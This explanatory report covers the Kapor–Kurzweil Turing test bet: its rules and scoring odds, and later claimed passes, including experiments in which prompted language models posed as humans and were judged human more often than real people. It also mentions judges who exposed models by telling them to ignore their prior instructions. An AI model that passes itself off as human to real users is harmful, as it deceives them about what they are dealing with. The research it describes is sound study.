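# The judging rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test bet

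## The 2002 bet and the arguments behind it

The Kapor–Kurzweil bet is a public wager on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In a Turing test, a judge converses by text with hidden humans and machines and tries to tell which is which. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass in time. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author known for his technology forecasts, bet that one would. The rules appeared online on 9 April 2002, together with an essay from each man and a reply by Kurzweil.

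The stake is $20,000. According to *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil's (2002) page on the Long Bets website, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as The Daily Dot later pointed out. Early press coverage is a little unreliable on the terms. *Wanna Bet?*, Wired magazine's article on the first long bets (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), gives the stake as $10,000. This is almost certainly one man's share, because the article also gives $1,000 for a bet on pilotless airliners that *Charities sure winners from nonprofit's long shots*, William Brand's (2002) article in the Oakland Tribune, put at $2,000. Brand's article gives the correct stake for the Turing test bet but reverses the sides, saying that Kapor expects the computer to succeed.

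The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager, which was its first long-term bet. According to Baer and colleagues, Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up Long Bets so that people who make large claims about the future would have to back them publicly with money and a written argument. The odds are always even. Each stake counts as a charitable donation from the day of the bet, and the organisation invests the money and keeps half of the growth to cover its costs. Neither bettor can therefore collect any money himself, and each stands to gain only the credit for having been right.

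### Turing's game and his forecast

The test goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss, and proposed a party game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

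Further on in the paper, Turing has a man play against the machine. The bet follows most later accounts, in which gender plays no part and the judge only has to tell a person from a computer.

Typed messages hide voice and appearance but still allow questions on almost any subject. In Turing's first sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess move, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes half a minute to answer the sum and is wrong by 100, which fits Turing's later remark that a machine built for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes. Another of his dialogues is closer to what Kapor and Kurzweil had in mind. An examiner asks a witness why a line of verse compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, then observes that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison.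 Every question builds on the previous answer. Turing likened this to an oral examination, in which the examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote.

Turing left much of his test unspecified. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which contains the bet's rules, lists among the gaps the length of the questioning and the sophistication of the judges and the human foils (the people the judges interview alongside the machine). Turing also didn't say how many games to play, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, although estimating a success rate requires a fair number.

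Readers have often mistaken a prediction in Turing's paper for a rule. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Readers have turned this into a pass mark, under which a computer must fool 30 per cent of judges in five minutes. The Daily Dot presented this as the definition of the test. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, call it "Turing's criterion", though they doubt that 30 per cent is a suitable benchmark.

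Turing introduced the sentence as a statement of his own beliefs, an estimate of how far computers would have come by the end of the century. The only standard he proposed for the game was the comparison with the man and the woman. The arithmetic is another reason to doubt the 30 per cent reading. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so one who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell people from machines fairly well. A machine that only just fulfils the forecast loses more than twice as often as it wins. Jones and Bergen discuss two stricter marks. One is 50 per cent, though a machine would also reach it if the judges were merely guessing. The other is the rate at which judges recognise real people as human.

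### Kapor's case

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, begins with the breadth of the conversation. A judge may bring up art, science, personal history or relationships, and may ask for analogies between them. He grants that a machine might one day get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show Jeopardy, because both depend on stored facts. He thinks it far less likely that a machine could combine things in new ways across everything people talk about. He adds that computers look smarter in theory to people with a low opinion of human beings.

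Kapor's central premise is that human intelligence is inseparable from a human life. People have bodies and constantly interact with their surroundings. Their feelings shape what they can think, and they are conscious and can reflect on themselves. A computer has no senses or feelings, so it has none of the experiences that people talk about all the time. A smart judge determined to expose it can steer the conversation toward those experiences.

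Kapor's argument about knowledge addresses the obvious objection that a machine need not have had an experience if it can write as though it had. Kurzweil expected machines to learn largely by reading. Kapor replies that people learn mostly by living, and that book learning builds on that. Much of what people know about movement, perception and emotion is tacit, which means they cannot put it into words and so nobody has written it down. A machine that had read an entire library would be enormously learned but would still have strange gaps in its knowledge, and these would give it away. This is the most useful part of the essay because it implies a testable prediction that machines taught from text should do well on facts and badly on ordinary human experience.

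The rest of the essay covers the field's record and Kurzweil's proposed method. Programs of the 1950s played checkers and proved theorems in geometry, and their makers expected much more progress than followed. In the 1980s investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, and lost the money when the systems proved brittle. Kurzweil proposes copying the brain, but Kapor objects that nobody knows whether a mind is only information processing. The brain works closely with the hormone system, which regulates emotion, and emotion in turn regulates thought. Kapor suspects that people will abandon the picture of the brain as a computer, as they abandoned the earlier picture of it as a telephone switchboard. These are reasons to doubt that Kurzweil's method would work by 2029, but they are much weaker objections to a machine built another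 way.

### Kurzweil's case and his reply

Kurzweil's essay stands beside Kapor's on the Kapor and Kurzweil page. He divides the problem into hardware and software, and for the hardware he offers an estimate of what the brain does:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 operations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach this figure before 2020, based on a long trend of exponential growth in computing. By his count, Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, was the fifth source of that growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology neared its limit, research shifted to the next. He held that the rate of growth was itself increasing, and called this the law of accelerating returns.

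Kurzweil conceded that speed alone would produce only very fast calculators. For the software, he looked to reverse engineering the brain by finding out how each region works and reproducing its method in a machine. He wrote that scientists had already done this for about two dozen of several hundred regions, and he expected scanners the size of blood cells to be travelling through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He also did not think the brain's initial design was impossibly complex. By his estimate, the human genome without its repetitions holds about 23 million bytes, far too few to list the brain's 100 trillion connections. The genome must therefore specify a process by which the brain wires itself as it interacts with the world. A machine built on the same plan would also need an education, but once it had mastered basic language, it could quickly read all of human literature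 and millions of websites.

*Response to Mitchell Kapor's “Why I Think I Will Win”* (Kurzweil, 2002) takes Kapor's points in turn and concedes more than the argument requires. Kurzweil says that machines will have bodies, real or virtual. He agrees that responding to emotion is the most complex thing people do, and for that reason makes it the main target of reverse engineering the brain. He considers the hormone system a small addition to the problem because it is orders of magnitude simpler than the nervous system. He shares Kapor's low opinion of expert systems and expects future machines to rely on pattern recognition instead. On consciousness, he distinguishes what a being feels from how it performs, and notes that the test measures performance.

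Kurzweil calls the remark about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He expects machines to learn from more than books, because they will have bodies, deal with people directly, and watch a great deal of human interaction over the web. He also admits a handicap that Kapor had not emphasized. A machine has no human past, so it must invent one and keep it consistent under questioning, which most people could not do convincingly either. Kurzweil concludes that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human in a valid test, and he was betting that one would.

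Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on what a judge should ask about, but disagreed on whether a machine could learn to talk convincingly about a human life without having lived one.

### Why both men wanted a long interview

Kurzweil drafted the rules in consultation with Kapor. They give each judge two hours with each candidate, on any subject. The length matters to Kapor's argument, which depends on judges having time to get past facts to things nobody has written down. In five minutes of small talk, a machine may never have to go beyond familiar material.

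Kurzweil's reason for wanting a long test is less obvious, since a short one would have been easier to win. He had written that no set of tricks would get a machine through a "properly designed" test unless it had fully human-level intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a cunning but quite unintelligent program might fool almost everyone for five minutes. Winning that way would not have supported Kurzweil's thesis, and he had little else to gain because the money was going to charity. The long interview also makes the test harder for his side in a way he had described himself, because the machine has to keep up an invented biography through two hours of questions.

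Relying so heavily on a "smart" judge and a "properly designed" test is risky because either man could dismiss an unwelcome result by saying that the judges were not smart enough or that the test was poorly designed. Rules fixed in advance leave less room for such objections.

### The premises after language models

Language models, which learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, partly test the arguments in both essays. The results so far count most against Kapor's premise about tacit knowledge. Fortune (2026) reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave two of OpenAI's models standard theory-of-mind questions, which test whether someone can work out what another person thinks or wants. GPT-3, from 2020, answered 40 per cent correctly and GPT-4 answered 95 per cent, although nobody had deliberately built the ability in. The models may have met similar questions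 in training, so the scores probably overstate their ability. Even so, text evidently contains far more about people's inner lives than Kapor supposed.

His advice to judges has held up better. When Jones and Bergen sorted the reasons people gave for their verdicts, 35 per cent concerned writing style, 27 per cent concerned social and emotional traits, and few concerned knowledge or reasoning. Questions that tested humour or human experience were more common in games where the judge was right, and questions about the weather or the day's activities were less common. This evidence comes from chats of at most five minutes with models that are now several generations old. It does not test Kapor's view that machines lack consciousness, which can affect the bet only if the lack shows in what a machine writes.

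Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn a great deal by reading. Reading has taken machines further than he expected in his reply, where he also relied on bodies and direct contact with people. The growth in computing that he counted on was also necessary, since models of this size could not have been built in 2002. He was less accurate about the software. In his later book, as summarized in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he still relied on brain scanning, with the resolution of the tools doubling every year. The engineers who built language models used artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, and trained them on text without first working out how the brain's regions operate.

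## How a trial is run and scored

In each trial, three judges chat by text with the same four hidden candidates: the Computer, which is the only machine entered, and three humans, called foils. After interviewing all four, each judge decides which candidates are human and ranks all four. The test takes place in a session of at least three trials. A three-person Committee, on which each side of the bet has a seat, picks the judges and foils and writes the detailed procedures.

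### Humans and computers

Kurzweil (2014) recalled in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* that he and Kapor needed months of discussion to settle the rules. Even "machine" and "human" were hard to define, he wrote, because it was unclear whether a judge could have nonbiological thinking processes in his or her brain, or whether the machine could have biological parts. The definitions that KurzweilAI published exclude both.

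The rules define a Human as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, without machine-enhanced intelligence. The ban on machine enhancement covers both external aids, such as a separate computer, and brain implants. Genetic enhancement beyond the human level of 2001 also disqualifies a person. The definition applies to the judges, the foils and the members of the Committee.

The clause about external computers now matters far more than the one about implants. Taken literally, it could exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a search engine or a chatbot, leaving few people eligible. A more workable reading is that nobody may use such help during a trial. A judge then couldn't run a candidate's answers through software that detects machine-written text or ask a language model to suggest questions, and a foil couldn't let a chatbot draft replies. The Committee would have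 to enforce this, probably by supervising the foils in person, because a foil with a phone could otherwise spoil the comparison unnoticed.

A Computer is any nonbiological intelligence, including its hardware and software. It may use any technology, but it may not contain a Human or biological neurons. It would be disqualified if a person secretly typed some of the answers or if it had a component grown from living brain cells. Nonbiological copies of neurons are acceptable, so a developer could use the approach based on brain research that Kurzweil expected to succeed. The definition doesn't limit size or cost, or prevent a developer from combining several language models or connecting them to the internet, although the Committee specifies the equipment and could forbid a connection.

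### Judges and foils

The Committee uses its "best judgment" to choose the three judges. The rules that Kapor and Kurzweil wrote require only that the judges be Humans, although both men have encouraged the common assumption that Turing test judges must be experts. Kapor pictured a smart judge set on exposing the machine, and Kurzweil complained in 2014 that "naïve judges" are easy to fool in a short chat.

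*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes Turing's judge as an average interrogator and quotes his condition that this person "should not be expert about machines". The Committee is supposed to follow Turing's 1950 paper where the rules leave something open, so a member who wanted ordinary judges would have a reasonable case. A member who wanted specialists could reply that the bet is about human-level intelligence and that a specialist is more likely to notice its absence. The choice of judges could easily decide a close trial, because the rules don't exclude someone who reads the output of language models every day and may recognise their typical phrasing within minutes.

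The rules exclude human foils whom the judges know personally or by reputation. Otherwise, a judge could recognise a friend's phrasing and immediately identify one of the humans. The rules set no such condition for the Computer, so a judge may have used the same model, or an earlier version of it, for years.

The foils are told to respond in as human a way as possible. Their ability matters because part of the scoring compares the Computer with them directly. A foil who gives short, bored answers for two hours makes the Computer look better than a lively one does. The Committee also has discretion in choosing the foils.

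### The interviews

Each judge interviews each candidate for two hours, which adds up as follows:

- 4 candidates × 2 hours = 8 hours for each judge
- 3 judges × 8 hours = 24 hours for each trial
- at least 3 trials × 24 hours = at least 72 hours for each session

The Computer and each foil spend 6 hours answering questions in a trial, and the Computer spends at least 18 hours doing so in a session. The three judges can work in parallel with different candidates, so a trial could fit into a single eight-hour day. The rules leave breaks and scheduling to the Committee, although such a day would be tiring and fatigue could make a foil's later answers sound less human.

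Long Now's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* assumes that a two-hour interview would make it much easier to tell a computer from a person. This is plausible, since a judge can return to an earlier answer and check whether the candidate still stands by it. But the extra time only helps a judge who does this, and the rules don't require any particular style of questioning.

The format is instant messaging as it existed in 2001, and the rules set no typing speed. Judges would recognize a machine that produced three faultless paragraphs in a second, so its developers would presumably slow it down unless the Committee's equipment slowed everyone's messages.

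All four candidates may lie about their lives, as the Computer has to. Letting the human foils lie makes a judge's work harder, because a false statement about a home town or a job no longer proves that a candidate is a machine. The foils have little reason to lie, though. The rules don't prevent the Computer from posing as a child or as someone writing in a second language. In 2014 Kurzweil objected to a chatbot that did both, because he thought the pose effectively restricted the conversation. The Committee would have to add a rule to ban such poses.

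### The two scoring conditions

At the end of the interviews, each judge gives a verdict of human or machine on each of the four candidates. The Computer passes the Human Determination Test if at least two of the three judges say it is human. Verdicts on the foils do not affect the result.

Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The Computer passes the Rank Order Test if its median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three foils. The median of three ranks is the middle value, so ranks of 1, 3 and 4 have a median of 3.

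The Computer must pass both tests. Press summaries have sometimes left out the ranking test. The Daily Dot, for example, mentioned only that the Computer must convince two of the three judges. It also said the conversations last eight hours in total, but that is the figure for each judge.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has explained that people can game a test in which the judge only declares whether a machine has behaved like a human, without having to choose between candidates. In the bet, a lenient judge could call all four candidates human and give the Computer a vote it had not earned. The ranking limits this problem because the judge must still put one of them last. The verdicts protect against weak human foils. Judges who thought they were talking to several machines might rank the Computer above two dull humans but still call it a machine, and it would then fail.

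The Computer passes in the following example trial, which assumes that each judge uses every rank once and calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No judge ranks the Computer last, so all three take it for human. Its median rank of 3 is higher than Foil C's and equal to Foil B's. Ties count, so the Computer has done well enough against two foils and doesn't need to match Foil A.

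With the ranks below, it fails.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Judges 1 and 2 both take the Computer for human, so it passes the Human Determination Test. But its median rank of 2 is higher than only Foil C's, so it fails the Rank Order Test and therefore the trial. It would have passed under the Daily Dot's summary of the rules.

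A median of 3 or 4 always passes the Rank Order Test. To finish above a Computer with a median of 3, a foil needs a median of 4, which requires at least two ranks of 4. The judges give only three ranks of 4 in total, so at most one foil can finish above the Computer. A median of 1 always fails. A median of 2 passes only if two foils also have medians of 2 or lower, which is unusual. In most trials, therefore, the Computer needs two judges to rank it in the top two, which is more than persuading them that it is probably a person.

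### The odds for a perfect imitator

If the judges cannot distinguish a Computer from the foils, its chance of passing a trial follows from the scoring conditions. The figures below were calculated for this report and do not appear in the rules. They assume that each judge ranks the candidates at random, independently of the other judges, and calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

Each judge then puts the Computer last with probability 1/4. The Computer passes the Human Determination Test if no judge does so or if only one does:

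(3/4)³ + 3 × (1/4) × (3/4)² = 27/64 + 27/64 = 27/32, or about 84%

In the Rank Order Test, the Computer always passes if its median rank is 3 or 4. This happens when at least two of the three judges place it in the upper half. Each judge does so with probability 1/2, so the chance that at least two do is also 1/2.

The Computer can also pass with a median of 2, provided that two foils have medians of 2 or lower. Three candidates must then each receive at least two ranks from the lower half. The judges have only six such ranks to give, so those three candidates share all of them equally, and the remaining foil is in the upper half every time. This means that each judge puts a different pair of the three at the bottom. A judge can choose the bottom pair in 6 ways, which makes 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations for the panel. The remaining foil can be any of 3 people, and the three pairs can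 fall to the three judges in 6 orders, so 18 of the 216 combinations fit. The Computer is in two of the bottom pairs, and its median is 2 unless it is last in both, which happens a quarter of the time:

(18/216) × (3/4) = 1/16

The total chance of passing the Rank Order Test is therefore:

1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, or about 56%

This is also the chance of passing the whole trial, because under these assumptions any Computer that passes the Rank Order Test also passes the Human Determination Test. If a Computer fails the Human Determination Test, at least two judges have ranked it last, so its median rank is 1, which always fails the Rank Order Test.

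A perfect imitator thus fails about 44% of trials, and so would a real person who secretly took the Computer's place. This is because the Rank Order Test nearly requires a place in the upper half, which only half of the candidates can have. To pass trials reliably, the Computer has to seem more human than most of the humans, which gives Kurzweil another reason for his view that a machine must surpass human intelligence to pass.

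The rules don't specify whether the judges know that exactly one candidate is a machine. The calculation fits judges who know, since each has a reason to pick out one candidate. Judges who don't know might call everyone human, and a perfect imitator's chance would stay at 56%. If every judge instead called the two lowest-ranked candidates machines, the Computer would need two judges to place it in the upper half, and its chance would fall to 50%. The missing instruction therefore makes little difference to a perfect imitator. It could matter much more for a weaker machine facing lenient judges, who might call it human often enough that only the ranking could keep it from passing.

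### How many trials the Computer must pass

A session has at least three trials, but Kapor and Kurzweil didn't specify how many the Computer must pass. This is the most serious gap in the scoring because the odds depend heavily on that number. The table below extends the calculation to three independent trials, for both the perfect imitator and a much weaker machine. Each judge takes the weaker machine for human only 30% of the time, a figure readers often mistake for Turing's pass mark. A judge who recognizes it as a machine ranks it 1 (least human), and a judge who doesn't is equally likely to rank it 2, 3 or 4. It passes a single trial about 12% of the time.

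| Trials the Computer must pass | Perfect imitator | Weaker machine |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% | 33% |
| At least two of three | 59% | 4% |
| All three | 18% | 0.2% |

For the perfect imitator, the three figures come from the single-trial chance of 9/16:

- at least one: 1 − (7/16)³ = 3,753/4,096
- at least two: 3 × (9/16)² × (7/16) + (9/16)³ = 2,430/4,096
- all three: (9/16)³ = 729/4,096

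Three judges and three trials are too few to measure a machine's ability with much precision. If the Computer needs to pass only one of the three trials, a machine that most judges identify correctly wins a third of the time. If it must pass all three, a perfect imitator loses more than four times out of five. If it must pass two, the weaker machine almost never wins, but a perfect imitator still loses about four times in ten.

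The literal wording favours Kurzweil. KurzweilAI defines a pass by the votes of three judges, who vote in every trial, so one successful trial seems to be enough. The introduction to the same rules supports a stricter reading, since it treats a computer as having human-level intelligence if judges cannot "reliably unmask" it. One success in three attempts is poor evidence of that. It would also be odd to require at least three trials merely to give the Computer more chances. Another option is to pool the votes and ranks from all the trials and score them once, which would reduce the influence of luck without requiring a set number of passes.

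The number of trials is also open, since three is only the minimum. With five trials, a perfect imitator would pass at least one 98% of the time and all five only 6% of the time. Extra trials would therefore help Kurzweil if one pass is enough, and Kapor if every trial must be passed. The Committee can fill in missing details, and it would need to set the number of trials and the number of passes required before a session begins, because once the votes are in, everyone will know who wins under each rule. KurzweilAI republished the rules in July 2020 without changing the wording on this point.

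It is also unclear whether the Committee must appoint new judges and foils for each trial. If the same judges return, they will already have spent two hours with the Computer and may recognise it, especially if it tells the same life story again. Even if they don't, their tastes will carry over from one trial to the next, so the trials will not be independent. In the extreme case, where every trial repeats the result of the first, a perfect imitator would have a 56% chance of success however many passes the Committee required. Fresh panels would avoid these problems, but a session of three trials would then need nine judges and nine foils.

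## Reported Turing test passes compared with the bet's rules

Researchers have announced several times since 2002 that a machine has passed the Turing test, but never under the rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. The best-known early claim, from 2014, was about a chatbot that most judges recognised as a machine. The results published in 2026 are much stronger, and the main doubt about them is whether the machines would do as well in two-hour interviews.

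### Eugene Goostman in 2014

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a computer program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. According to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, it used five-minute online chats to convince 10 of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London that it was a real person. That was 33%, above the organisers' threshold of 30%.

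Critics objected first to the threshold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, traced it to the familiar misreading of Turing's forecast. A Harvard blog post, *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), argued that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance at identifying it, whereas these judges had been right almost 70% of the time. *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* set a far higher standard, requiring a machine that could pass as a pen pal for life. The bet's two hours would also be too short by that standard.

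After the announcement, people around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning the bet, but he replied that they were premature. He objected to the short chats and the childish persona, and he published a transcript of his own conversation with the program. He asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if it held two and he added two more. The program answered that it had forgotten the exact number, and it repeated the same sentences when he asked about three boxes of two marbles each. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it. A judge in one of the bet's two-hour interviews would find faults like these in the first few minutes.

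Kapor agreed. According to the Long Now Foundation, when it asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, he answered "Not at all". The numbers support them both, since a machine that fools each judge with a probability of one third has only a 7/27 chance, about 26%, of winning two votes out of three, and in the bet it would still have to pass the ranking.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted such early claims and expected knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", to debunk them. He also predicted that machines would cross the real threshold long before most people agreed that one had passed. If he is right, continuing disagreement is poor evidence that machines still fall short.

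### The UC San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a far more careful experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge chatted on a split screen with one human and one machine and had to pick the human. Participants took turns as the judge and as the human being judged. Games lasted at most five minutes, messages could have at most 300 characters, and a typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

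This three-party test is harder for a machine than a test with a single candidate, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person and cannot call both human.

All the language models received a prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and other facts that the participants would know. Some also received a persona prompt, which described a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt and the two main models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, after trying five prompts and seven models.

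Over 1,023 games, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human 73% of the time. LLaMa with the same prompt had a win rate of 56%. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. The results also varied between the two groups of participants, and in a later 15-minute experiment:

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
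| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a control. A win rate near 50% could mean that judges can't tell a machine from a person, or that bored judges were clicking at random. Random clicking would have given ELIZA a win rate near 50% too, but it won only 23% of its games, so the judges were paying at least some attention. This is a fairly weak check because it shows only that they could identify a very primitive program. Some of those who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

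Guessing cannot explain why judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, because judges who see no difference between two candidates split evenly. Jones and Bergen propose that judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. They add that the humans might have done as well if they had received GPT-4.5's instruction to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

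The students were better judges than the Prolific workers. They could ask about campus life, and more of their questions were about logic and maths, but they did better with almost every type of question. LLaMa's win rate differed by about 20 points between the two groups, which suggests that a lot could depend on the Committee's choice of judges and foils.

For the 15-minute experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific, who completed 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Judges could not end a game early, and the typical conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, so both passed. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant.

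### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Most judges roughly followed Kapor's advice to talk about human life.

Questions about human experience, which had been associated with correct verdicts in the 2023 experiment, were among the least effective in the later experiment, along with questions about the weather. Jones and Bergen suggest that a model can easily describe being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because its training text is full of such descriptions. This is a serious problem for Kapor's case.

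Judges were most often right when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Verdicts were also more accurate when judges noticed how a candidate handled questions, or judged a candidate to be human because it didn't know something.

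An earlier pilot study gives more support to Kapor's side. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, had rock climbers question ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber. The model passed on several topics, but its answers about bodily experience, such as the fear felt on a climb, revealed that it was a machine. The judges were experts in climbing and could compare its answers with their own experience. The model is old, though, and nobody has repeated the test with a current one.

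### A Finnish test without a time limit

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and set no time limit. They expected the judges to win, since models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Thirty-six people completed the game in May 2026. Each judge asked a person and the model the same questions, read the two answers side by side, and gave a final verdict after at least three questions.

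In the 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times. The researchers counted the other 3 as undecided because those judges had reported the lowest level of confidence. The model therefore met the researchers' criterion that accuracy should not differ significantly from chance. A small sample makes that criterion easier to meet, and this result is also compatible with judges who can spot the machine about two times in three.

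Slang misled many judges. In 23 of the judgements made after single questions, the judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Only 2 were correct and 15 were wrong, because the slang usually came from the model. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue, whereas a Computer in the bet would not have this information.

The model came up with the persona itself after the researchers described the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt. The persona was a casual young Finn who makes small slips and forgets details. Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have done both.

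The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, compared with two hours in the bet, and the median judge asked only five questions. Each judge was also answering another judge's questions at the same time, which presumably used up much of the session. The 15-minute conversations at UC San Diego contained about twice as many exchanges.

Older models did much worse in three-party tests. Jones and Bergen cite earlier experiments in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. One of these used GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and also had no time limit. Given the Finnish result, the model's age or a weaker prompt is a likelier explanation for the judges' success than the extra time.

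### How far the tests are from the bet

| Test | Time per candidate | Judges | Human comparators | Question to the judge | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | 2 hours | 3 per trial, chosen by the Committee | 3 foils | Is each candidate human or machine? How do all four rank? | Two of three votes, and a median rank no lower than that of two foils |
| Eugene Goostman | 5 minutes | 30 | Hidden people, in simultaneous chats | Human or machine? | 30% of judges fooled |
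| Jones and Bergen, first experiments | 5 minutes, shared by two candidates | 284 students and Prolific workers | 1 per game | Which of the two is human? | Win rate not significantly below 50% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer experiment | 15 minutes, shared by two candidates | 205 Prolific workers | 1 per game | Which of the two is human? | Win rate not significantly below 50% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit; games of 30 to 100 minutes, shared by two candidates | 36 volunteers | 1 per game | Which of the two is human? | Accuracy not significantly different from chance |

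The number of judges matters as much as the length of the interviews. GPT-4.5's 73% is an average over 254 games, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Each trial of the bet has three judges, so a session of three trials produces only nine votes on the Computer. Even 20 rounds can be too few for a clear result. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends and colleagues of one of the researchers played a ten-minute game in which they tried to tell the real person from a machine imitating him or her. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds, which does not differ significantly from guessing.

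A rough calculation translates the win rates into the bet's terms. Suppose that each judge fills in the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining candidates in proportion to a weight. Each foil has a weight of 1. The Computer's weight is its wins divided by its losses, so that it beats any single foil as often as it beat people in the experiment. For GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, this is 185/69, or 2.68. The chance that a judge places it first or second is then:

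2.68/5.68 + (3/5.68) × (2.68/4.68) ≈ 77%

If judges call only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, GPT-4.5 would pass about 89% of trials. The same method gives 72% for GPT-5 in the 15-minute experiment, compared with 56% (9/16) for a perfect imitator. GPT-4.5 without the persona, which judges picked as the human in only 36% of games, would still pass 32% of trials. One successful trial would therefore be weak evidence of how good a machine was. All these figures hold only if win rates from short chats would stay the same over two hours of questions.

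### Whether longer interviews expose machines

The 15-minute experiment is the best evidence that extra time doesn't help judges much. Both language models passed, and judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer. LLaMa's overall win rate was 56% in both the short and the long games.

That match is partly a coincidence, because the short games included the students, who were harder to fool. Among Prolific workers alone, LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, and the short and long games used different workers, but both drops are in the direction Kapor would expect. There is no such comparison for GPT-5, which did not play the five-minute games. A slow decline over two hours is still possible, although the experiment rules out a collapse within 15 minutes.

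Transcripts can contain signs of a machine that the original judges missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, correctly picked the human in 89% of the pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. The persona prompt barely affected GPTZero's accuracy, but it cut accuracy from 96% to 59% for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and from 69% to 40% for people. Longer conversations were not consistently easier for people or software to judge.

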